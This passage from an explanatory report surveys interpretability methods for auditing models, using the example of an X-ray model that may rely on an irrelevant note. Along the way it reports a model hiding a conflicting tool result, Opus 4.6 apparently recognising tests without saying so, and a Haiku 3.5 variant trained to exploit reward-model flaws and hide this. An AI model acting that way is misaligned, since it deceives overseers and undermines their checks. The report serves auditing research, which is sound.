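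The objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, and copies with no preparation produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Claude a piece of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. Claude never received the activation, so its summaries are guesses from the text alone. Training on these summaries brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbaliser close to its initial writing style.

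The NLAs for three Claude models each read a single layer, two thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma 3 4B's decoder, that would be about layer 23. Each description covers one position, so a full reading of the film and the note would take 356 descriptions of that one layer.

### Uses in audits

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the other language well before the model wrote in it, as if the user were not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

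Another case is much closer to the film and the note. A user gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It had two sources for its answer, and the auditors wanted to know which one it had used. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this hypothesis with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual learned features affect a particular answer. The evidence of reliance came from this graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91, computed from the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 from the tool.

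The developers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, a second model read the descriptions of 50 random positions and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. It flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6's output never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the developers tried it. But the method missed clear cases. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, and the descriptions of neighbouring positions didn't mention this.

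In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the models that grade answers during training, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's quirks without access to the training data, but agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks the agents found. Its success depended on reading a layer just before the model's midpoint. NLA descriptions of a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular quirks but never the reward models behind them, so an auditor who reads only one layer may miss information that is readable in another.

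### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim in the descriptions against that text. The text supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims that named a particular person or thing, and 24% of claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA identified the subject but also named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

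Small open models seem to do much worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which a language model judged 21% of an NLA's claims plausible before reinforcement learning and 7.6% afterwards. A second NLA, first trained on deliberately false descriptions, ended with 0.7% of its claims judged plausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. The Qwen and Claude percentages are not strictly comparable because the judges and instructions differed. But in another evaluation the paper cites, on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, nearly every description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

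Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several positions, because those were more often true. Deleting a claim and measuring the rise in reconstruction error is less helpful. The error rose more on average for true claims than for false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

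This advice is of limited help with the film and the note. The theme "a medical text that mentions an effusion" fits both inputs. Whether the effusion is in the chest or the knee is a detail, and claims about details were unsupported about three times in four. The auditor can at least check claims about the input against the film or the note. The confabulation figures don't cover claims about the model's processing, such as "the model is taking its answer from the note".

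### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Suppose someone alters an NLA so that its verbaliser writes "knee" wherever it would have written "chest", and "chest" wherever it would have written "knee". They also make the reconstructor swap the two words back before it reads the text. Every reconstruction is exactly the same as before, and so is the FVE, but a description that placed the effusion correctly now places it wrongly. Denamganaï proves this for any reversible relabelling $\sigma$ of the possible descriptions:

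$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that the step on its right happens first. Since $\sigma$ and $\sigma^{-1}$ cancel, even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings.

A swap this neat is unlikely in practice, because training starts from ordinary English and penalises departures from it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so they found little sign of a private code. Denamganaï also accepts that, among the NLAs people actually train, those with better reconstruction may also produce more accurate text.

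A simpler problem is that an NLA could always leave out whether the effusion is in the chest or the knee and lose hardly any FVE. Small nodules posed the same problem for reconstructed films.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a philosophical objection that applies even when the descriptions are in normal English. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. In their example, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description lists those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news leaves the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false claim lowers the score only as much as the new wording shifts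 the reconstruction. The description "The note mentions an effusion, and the model is copying its answer from there" has the same two parts. A good reconstruction might support the first part, but it is no evidence for the second.

The developers' best reply comes from editing descriptions. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with the related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they made this addition strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, although the steering worked only about half the time. In another test, a system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward while the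 user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers more often.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the evidence comes from intervening on the model, not from the reconstruction score. They seem to be right, and the developers recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld also worry that no such check may exist for a hidden aim or an unspoken belief, which is where auditors would most like to use NLAs. Descriptions of the X-ray model are easier to check because an auditor can swap either input.

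### Telling a true account from a close rival

The confabulation figures count false claims, but a description with many false claims could still help a reader if the claims that matter are true. Denamganaï tested this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, with about 95 conversations each. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A second language model was given the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account.

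Some rivals look wrong even without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with the description of a different conversation. If $A$ is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, and $A_0$ is the share with the wrong description, the gain from the right description is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For Qwen, $A$ was 0.615 and $A_0$ was 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was 26%. A reader with the conversation itself gained almost 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from. For Qwen, the same reader ranked the true account above 86% of the alternatives when those were accounts of other conversations.

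Confusing a chest effusion with a knee effusion is an error of the first kind, between near neighbours, so these results are discouraging. But the NLA may not be the cause. A single activation may not contain every detail of a conversation, and a linear probe on the same activations gained only 17% for Qwen.

### More than the prompt already tells

Even an accurate description may be useless to an auditor who already has the film and the note. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalisers report anything that can't be inferred from the input text. They gave two verbalisers activations from prompts that each named something, such as a country, and asked questions about it, such as which currency the country uses. They then asked an ordinary copy of the model the same questions, giving it the prompt's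 text but no activations.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary copy and LIT, a trained verbaliser and forerunner of activation oracles, both averaged 64%. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without special training, averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the ordinary copy 68%. A high score on such questions is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser has extracted any information beyond the prompt.

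Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the target model on facts about invented people, which the verbaliser had never encountered. When a person's name hinted at the answer, LIT named the right home country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no hint, the figure fell to 3%. When the names and facts were entirely made up, LIT got no answers right, although the target model had learned the facts.

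They also did the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have got nothing right, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the type of fact. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, because each type had at most ten possible answers. A verbaliser trained on hospital records could therefore make the same mistake as the decoder that drew fluid because of the portable-scanner label.

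Li and colleagues' main experiments don't cover activation oracles or NLAs, and there is some evidence that both can reveal information that isn't in the prompt. The oracle from Karvonen and colleagues recovered some secret words that appeared nowhere in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that NLAs could do this too. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the NLA describe the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. On models trained to give harmful advice, the NLAs did better than a method without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods.

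The concealed reward-model flaws are weaker evidence because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built that NLA from the model under investigation, so the verbaliser's own weights already contained the secret. The NLA did reveal the secret, and an auditor would build one the same way for a real product, but the verbaliser may not have read the secret from the activation. The secret-word tests avoid this problem because their verbalisers came from the original models.

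Describing the difference between two activations may also help separate what the film contributes from what the note contributes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king − man + woman". At the word's own position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions included the expected answer (here, "queen"), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. An auditor could subtract the activation for a film without fluid from the one for a film with fluid, using the same note both times. Much of what the note contributes should cancel, leaving mainly what the film adds. This is untested here, and a film is far more complicated than a word.

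### Did the model follow the hint?

Denamganaï's second experiment comes closest to the irrelevant note. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with or without a hint in the prompt. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code or an answer from unauthorised access. The task was to tell from the NLA's description whether the hint had caused the answer. For one question, the runs were:

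| Run | Hint points to | Model's answer | Did the hint cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | none | B | no hint to follow |
| Hint to another option | D | D | yes |
| Hint to the model's own choice | B | B | no |

The last two prompts both contain a hint that the model's answer agrees with, so only the run without a hint distinguishes them.

A reader who knows the subject could score well just by assuming that the model followed the hint whenever the hinted option is wrong. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on cases where every hint pointed to a wrong option. The activation came from the position just before the answer letter, where a linear probe had best distinguished the two kinds of case.

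The language model reading Qwen's descriptions gained nothing on this question. Other automatic readers of the descriptions or activations gained at most 8% for either Qwen or Gemma 3 12B. The 465 descriptions for Qwen and 630 for Gemma covered the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due, but none mentioned a hint. Yet the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on the two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. A simple method could therefore read information from the activations that the descriptions left out.

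If the same holds for the X-ray model, a description of the last position might mention a chest X-ray and an upcoming diagnosis but not the knee note, even when the answer came entirely from the note. An auditor can't treat that omission as evidence that the model ignored the note.

The experiment covered only short answers without written reasoning. Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one position, and descriptions nearer the hint might have mentioned it. The experiment was also a poor test of activation oracles. Readers gained no more than 5% from the oracle's text, but the oracle received only the request "Describe this text", at a layer it wasn't trained on. A direct question about the hint might have worked better, though it could also have suggested the answer.

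The correct labels came from running the model again without the hint. An auditor who can remove the knee note and rerun the model gets the same information without a verbaliser. A description is more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to remove, as with the language-switching fault in Opus 4.6.

### From text to X-rays

All the experiments above used text prompts, so they do not show how well a verbaliser would describe an X-ray. Researchers could test this by starting with the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released for four open models, including Gemma 3 12B and 27B, both of which accept images. The Gemma verbalisers could take activations from image positions without software changes.

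The verbaliser might not describe that activation well, because the NLAs learned from text. Wybitul and colleagues found that text and images share directions for at least some concepts in Gemma 3 4B, so a verbaliser might recognise a familiar object in a photograph. It is much less certain whether it would recognise fluid at the base of a lung, and its description would probably be just as fluent if it didn't.

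An auditor could test whether the descriptions reflect what is in the film by giving the model films with known findings and no note, then asking a radiologist to match each description to its film. The alternatives should be films of similar patients with a different finding, because otherwise a description as general as "chest X-ray" could be enough for a match. Repeating the test with descriptions of the wrong films would show how many matches come from guessing.

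## Changing a layer's contents to see whether the answer depends on them

Removing the knee note and rerunning the model shows whether the answer depends on the note, but not which layers and positions carry the effect. Probes, lenses and verbalisers find content in a layer without showing that the answer depends on it. To test whether the answer depends on what a particular layer and position contain, an auditor can change the activations there during a run and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

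### Copying activations between two runs

The usual method is activation patching, which needs two inputs that differ in one respect. In this case, one input has the real film, which shows fluid on the lung, and the other has another patient's film without fluid. Both have the same note and question.

1. Run the model on the real film. Record the activations and the log-odds of "effusion".
2. Run it on the swapped film and record the log-odds.
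3. Run it on the swapped film again, but at one layer replace the activations at some positions with those from step 1.
4. Let the later layers continue from the altered activations, and record the new log-odds.

The result is the share of the answer that the patch restores:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{swapped}}{\text{real} - \text{swapped}}$$

A share of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that the model answered as if it had received the real film. Suppose the auditor patches all 256 image positions, first at layer 5 and then at layer 20, with these invented results:

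| Run | Log-odds of "effusion" | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Real film | 2.0 | |
| Swapped film | −1.0 | |
| Swapped film, image positions patched at layer 5 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| Swapped film, image positions patched at layer 20 | −0.7 | 0.10 |

At layer 5, the image positions still hold nearly everything that the answer needs from the film. By layer 20, attention has carried this information to the question positions and the last position, and the remaining layers mostly take it from there. A probe on the image positions at layer 20 might still detect the fluid with 95% accuracy, even though the answer now depends little on what those positions hold. The patch at layer 5 shows that the model did use the film, despite the low share at layer 20.

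Some patches are uninformative because their result is known in advance. Patching every position of a layer always gives a share of 1, since the later layers then receive the same input as in the first run. Patching the image positions after the last layer always gives 0, since the model computes its answer from the last position alone.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer image model that counts black shapes and found this mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's activation between runs no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, yet copying one shape's activation from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one made the model answer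 "two". A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that the model isn't using the content. The evidence comes from 20 pairs of artificial pictures and one small model, and part of the final-layer result follows from the architecture, because the model takes its answer from a separate position.

### Was it the film or the note?

The probe for "effusion" at the last position of layer 20 could not tell fluid in the chest from fluid in the knee. Patching can settle the source if the auditor does it twice, once with runs that differ only in the film and once with runs that differ only in the note. Anything the first patch restores must have come from the film, and anything the second restores must have come from the note. For the second pair, the auditor keeps the real film and replaces "effusion" in the note with a word that takes up the same number of tokens, so that the positions still line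 up. With invented figures for patching the last position at layer 20:

| What differs between the runs | Original | After the swap | After the patch | Restored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| Note | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The shares are nearly equal, but they are shares of very different amounts. The last position carries 2.4 units of log-odds from the film and only 0.3 from the note, so this answer depends mainly on the film, which an auditor who reported only the shares would have missed.

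A patch can also carry the wrong kind of content. If the model chooses from a lettered list, the activation at the last position might hold the finding "effusion", or it might already hold the letter B. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) handles this by building each pair of inputs so that every kind of information a patch could carry leads to a different answer. For the X-ray, the auditor could make "effusion" option B in the first run and option D in the second. If the second run, once patched, answers D, the patch carried the finding, and if it answers B, the patch carried only the letter.

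### Routes through vision-language models

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed map of where image content reaches the answer. The researchers paired pictures that call for different answers to the same question, then patched the image positions, the text positions and the last position separately at each layer. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and replicated the key results in two other model families.

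The route from image to answer depended on the task. When the model had to name an object, patching the image positions restored the answer even late in the network, while patching the text positions had no effect at any layer, so the last position reads the object's identity directly from the image positions. When the model had to say where one object was relative to another, the information first moved to the text positions, and patching the image positions had no effect after that. In a test that combined text positions from one picture with image positions from another, the answer matched the text positions' picture for 91.4% of natural photographs in the relation task, but only 3.3% in the naming task. When asked for the location of a single object, the model used the direct route for simple coloured shapes and the route through the text positions for photographs.

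Listing the possible answers in the prompt also moved part of the naming task to the text route, though paraphrases that kept the same task and format made no difference. An auditor should therefore use the hospital's own prompt when patching the model. The model may also use different routes to name an effusion and to say which side it is on, so a result for one task may not hold for the other.

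*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a blue banana. In each of ten models, linear probes could already detect the visible colour a tenth of the way through the layers, with an AUC above 0.86. The probes' confidence was about the same whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow", so the models that answered "yellow" evidently still encoded the visible colour.

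Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a run on an ordinary yellow banana into the run on the blue one, using 100 pictures for each of nine models. Replacing the activations at every position in a chosen layer changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. Any layer should give the same result, because patching every position reproduces the run on the yellow banana, so this result doesn't support their conclusion that the model settles the conflict at the chosen layer. Comparing positions is more informative. Patching only the image positions changed 51% to 84% of answers, while patching only the text positions changed at most 2% and patching only the last position at most 1%. This agrees with the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects. Auditors who patch only the last position, as is common with text models, could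 therefore wrongly conclude that the layer has no role.

Neither study used medical images, but *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) added a misleading sentence to questions about medical pictures. This is closer to the case of the film and the note, although the misleading sentences bear directly on the question and a knee note doesn't. Hulu-Med 4B, an open medical model, followed the misleading sentence in 44.6% of cases when it came before the question and in 98.2% when it came just before the answer. Patching in activations from a run without the sentence reduced its influence most at layers 12 to 17 in Hulu-Med 4B and at layers 14 to 20 in InternVL3.5 4B, a general model.

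Zhu and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each move information between positions. Silencing six heads in Hulu-Med lowered the share of answers that followed the sentence from 44.6% to 14.4%. Silencing six random heads lowered it only to 40.8%, so general damage doesn't explain the effect. When the sentence came just before the answer, 70.3% of answers still followed it after the six heads were silenced, which suggests that the text can also influence the answer in other ways.

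After the researchers silenced the heads, a probe could still detect conflicting text in the input as well as before. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow that text, did much worse. The model's answer now depended less on the misleading sentence.

The claim that this treatment does no harm is weaker. Only 0.5% of answers went from right to wrong, and Zhu and colleagues infer from this that ordinary diagnosis is almost unaffected. But that figure seems to come from the cases with misleading text, since another 30.8% of answers went from wrong to right, and the difference between the two matches, within rounding, the fall from 44.6% to 14.4%. A hospital would want the same count for ordinary films.

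### Erasing a property

Patching replaces everything at a position, including the ribs, the heart and any tubes. To test whether the answer depends on one property, the auditor can erase just that property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by turning a probe into a tool for removal:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's activations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses. If the direction $w$ has length 1, the activation $a$ becomes $a - (w \cdot a)\,w$.
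3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a probe can do no better than guess the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how its answers change.

Removing directions from an activation damages it regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They tested how well BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per activation, predicted words from its final layer. Its accuracy was about 94% with nothing removed.

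| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily detect phrase boundaries, but removing them didn't hurt the model's performance, so the model wasn't using them at that point. Removing parts of speech hurt performance far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the model relied on parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues conclude the same about grammatical relations, but that result is hard to interpret because their procedure had removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing random ones hurt performance almost as much.

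Erasing a property may also erase others correlated with it. To check for this, the researchers gave the model the correct part of speech as an explicit label and retrained the output step. Accuracy returned to 97.3%, so losing the part of speech was enough to explain the drop. In the X-ray example, erasing "fluid" may also erase the portable-scanner label, unless the two vary independently in the probe's training films.

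This method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. So if the answer doesn't change after fluid is erased at layer 5, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The auditor should also probe the later layers, and erase the property there too if it has come back.

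### Turning a learned feature up or down

A sparse autoencoder's learned features offer a narrower target. The auditor can change one feature's strength by adding a multiple of its direction $d$ to the activation, which researchers call steering:

$$a' = a + \alpha d$$

*PSF-Med* (2026) applied this method to MedGemma 4B, which sometimes changes its answer about an X-ray when someone rewords the question. When the answer changed, one feature at layer 17 tended to change strength too. The researchers set $\alpha$ to cancel that change and left the rest of the activation alone. Across 158 reversed answers, this recovered an average of 44.8% of the lost margin between the two options and restored the original answer in 23 cases. The feature is evidently part of the cause in many cases, but rarely all of it.

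Cancelling a change that really occurred is better evidence of reliance than pushing a feature beyond its usual range, because a strong enough push can change an answer along a direction that normally plays no part in it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used steering to make models more often report an object's visible colour instead of its usual one. Adding the average difference in a layer's contents between altered and ordinary pictures raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models, and adjusting 100 learned features raised it by 2.0 to 3.8. The largest gain was 11 of 293 pictures, and the figures may be somewhat inflated because they are for the best layer tried in each model. In InternVL2, steering worked best at layer 3 and did almost nothing at the layer where the visible colour overtakes the usual one in the lens readings, so the layer where an auditor can read a decision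 may come too late to change it.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) builds such tests into a five-stage method: state the hypotheses in advance, extract candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and measure how well the result works as a monitor. The paper applies the method to GPT-2 small as it completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Earlier research had established which attention heads matter for this task, so there was a known answer to compare with.

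Patching found the same heads. One head in layer 9 alone restored 102% of the gap between the two runs, while another in layer 10 restored −54%, meaning it moved the result in the opposite direction. The shares for separate parts can fall below 0% or above 100%, and they need not add up to 100%. Salazar and colleagues capped theirs at 0% and 100%, which would hide a part that works against the answer.

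Munigety then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one feature lowered the log-odds of the corresponding name by 0.67 on average, from about 3.7. With 15 removed at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the model has other pathways for the task. That may be true, but each feature stands for one name and each prompt has one right answer, so most of the 15 were irrelevant to any given prompt. Removing several features for the same name would be a better test.

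The more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56, though with only ten features this could be chance. Still, the feature that looks most like "effusion" may not be the one that affects the answer most.

### Counting the bits an answer needs

Information-bottleneck attribution works on a whole layer at once and estimates how much information the answer needs from each part. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, replace part of every number $R$ in a layer with noise:

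$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has the same mean and variance as $R$ normally does. With $\lambda = 1$ the number passes unchanged, and with $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. The method then adjusts a separate $\lambda$ for each number to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{information}}$$

The first term is the penalty for losing the answer, the second is the amount of information that gets through, and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between them. If $R$ lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, the information it passes, in bits, is

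$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

When a number is two standard deviations above its mean, $\lambda = 0.5$ passes 1.18 bits and $\lambda = 0$ passes none. Adding up the bits for each region of the image gives a map. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces supplied up to 3 bits per pixel, and a tree supplied almost none.

The estimate treats the numbers as independent, so it can be too high but not too low. If a region scores zero, the network could have given its answer without it. Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. If either the film or the note would be enough for the answer "effusion", the solution that lets through the least information keeps one and replaces the other with noise. The note could then score zero even though the model normally relies on it. The adjusted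 networks also tended to give their answer with a probability close to 1, because the noise had removed the evidence against it.

Schulz and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, and *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023) applies it to pictures of cells. The method's maps would need checking before being used on a vision-language model, because other kinds of heatmap have performed badly on such models. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared heatmaps for medical vision-language models with the effect of altering each part of the X-ray. The heatmaps overlapped the relevant region no better than random ones did. In the MedGemma models and Qwen3-VL, areas that received more attention tended to have less effect on the answer. The result held for six heatmap methods, but the same test found strong localisation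 in classifiers trained only on chest X-rays.

### States the model never produces

All these tests put the model in a state it didn't reach by itself. When the auditor patches the image positions at layer 20, they represent a lung with fluid while the text positions still represent a clear one. No real film produces that combination, so the later layers may respond to it unusually.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example of how this can mislead. A network receives four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and passes them to three units:

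$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if any unit is above zero, and "B" otherwise. Inputs of class A give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0), which switch on $u_1$, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which switch on $u_2$. Inputs of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on none of the units. No natural input switches on $u_3$.

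A researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B activation, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". But $u_1$ and $u_2$ are still at zero, and the whole effect comes from $u_3$, so this answer doesn't prove that the difference captures how the network recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations and testing again. In this example, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units at zero, so the effect disappears. They also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their normal range and repeating it in different contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same alteration produces "A" in some contexts and a third class, "C", in others, although the unaltered network would never answer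 "C" in those contexts.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates part of this check. It measures each patched activation's distance from the average of normal ones, scaled by their usual spread, and flags distances above 2. That threshold is far too low for long activations. A normal activation of 2,560 numbers typically scores about 51, so the auditor should set the threshold from the scores of ordinary films. The check should also cover the layers after the patch, because a mismatch between film and text positions may appear only after attention combines them.

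*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used noise instead of a second picture. It added enough noise to the image positions to reduce the model to guessing, then restored one component at a time. This shows which components can bring the answer back, but it has the same drawback as replacing the whole film with noise.

### Directions off the normal route

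Searching for the direction with the greatest effect on the answer can also turn up one that the model doesn't normally use, a problem Grant and colleagues trace to a 2023 demonstration by Makelov. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 for films with fluid and −1 for films without it, but the later layers ignore it. A second number is 0 for every film, but increasing it would raise the odds of "effusion". A search could settle on the diagonal direction between them, because copying the fluid film's value along that diagonal turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The change in the second number then changes the answer, although the model never uses either number to recognise fluid.

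Copying the entire activation exposes the error, because it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which leaves the second number at zero and the answer unchanged. An auditor should be suspicious when copying a single direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation. This check belongs in the third stage of Munigety's scheme, which tests whether a feature that correlates with a concept also has an effect.

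### Backup routes and duplicate causes

A model may also compensate for an intervention. In the naming task, patching had shown that the last position reads the image directly. Yet when Salazar and colleagues blocked that position from attending to the image, accuracy on photographs rose by 1.4 percentage points. They also replaced the picture with noise and patched in text positions from a run on the real picture, and the model gave the right answer for 81.9% of photographs. The text positions contain a usable copy of the object's identity, but the model doesn't normally need it.

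An auditor who had only blocked the direct route would have concluded that the model doesn't use it, but blocking a route only tests whether the model can answer without it. Patching between two intact runs better tests what the model normally uses, because both routes remain available. However, patching makes the two routes carry conflicting information, and the route that determines the answer then may not be the only one that contributes when they agree.

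Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, separates such backups, which take over only when the main cause fails, from causes that act at the same time and are each sufficient. Backups are easier to find: remove the component already known to matter, then search again for others that now affect the answer. Simultaneous causes can hide each other completely. Suppose the image positions and the text positions at layer 12 both carry the finding, and either is enough for log-odds of 2.0:

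| Positions patched | From the swapped run into the real one | From the real run into the swapped one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Image only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Text only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | −1.0 | 2.0 |

In the first column, neither patch alone changes anything, so the auditor would find no cause. In the second, each patch restores the whole answer. If the answer needed both sets of positions, the results in the two columns would be swapped. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions and intervening on sets of components as well as single ones. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patched in both directions between two prompts about the same picture, one that led the model to answer from the image and one that led it to answer from general knowledge.

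Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous sufficient causes in a large language model, where causes usually add up and each has some visible effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL show a milder form of the problem. Patching the text positions never changed the answer, patching the image positions changed 57 of 100 answers, and patching all positions changed 82. The text positions therefore mattered in about 25 cases, but only when the image positions were patched too. The researchers' general conclusion that text positions have no causal role is too strong for this model.

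Testing every combination is impossible. The film and the note occupy 356 positions in each of 34 layers, which makes 12,104 single patches before any are combined. With so many to choose from, an auditor can usually find one that supports the explanation they favour. The first stage of Munigety's method guards against this by requiring the auditor to decide beforehand which positions to patch and what share would count as reliance.

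The fourth stage, repeating the tests under changed conditions, also mattered in GPT-2. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the features for each name were still strongly active, and the most important attention head restored 96% of the gap instead of 102%. But the average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Similarly, if a doctor reworded the question, a feature for fluid could stay just as readable but lose half its influence on the answer, so the auditor needs to repeat both the reading and the intervention for each wording.

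## Whether these methods catch shortcuts that are known to be there

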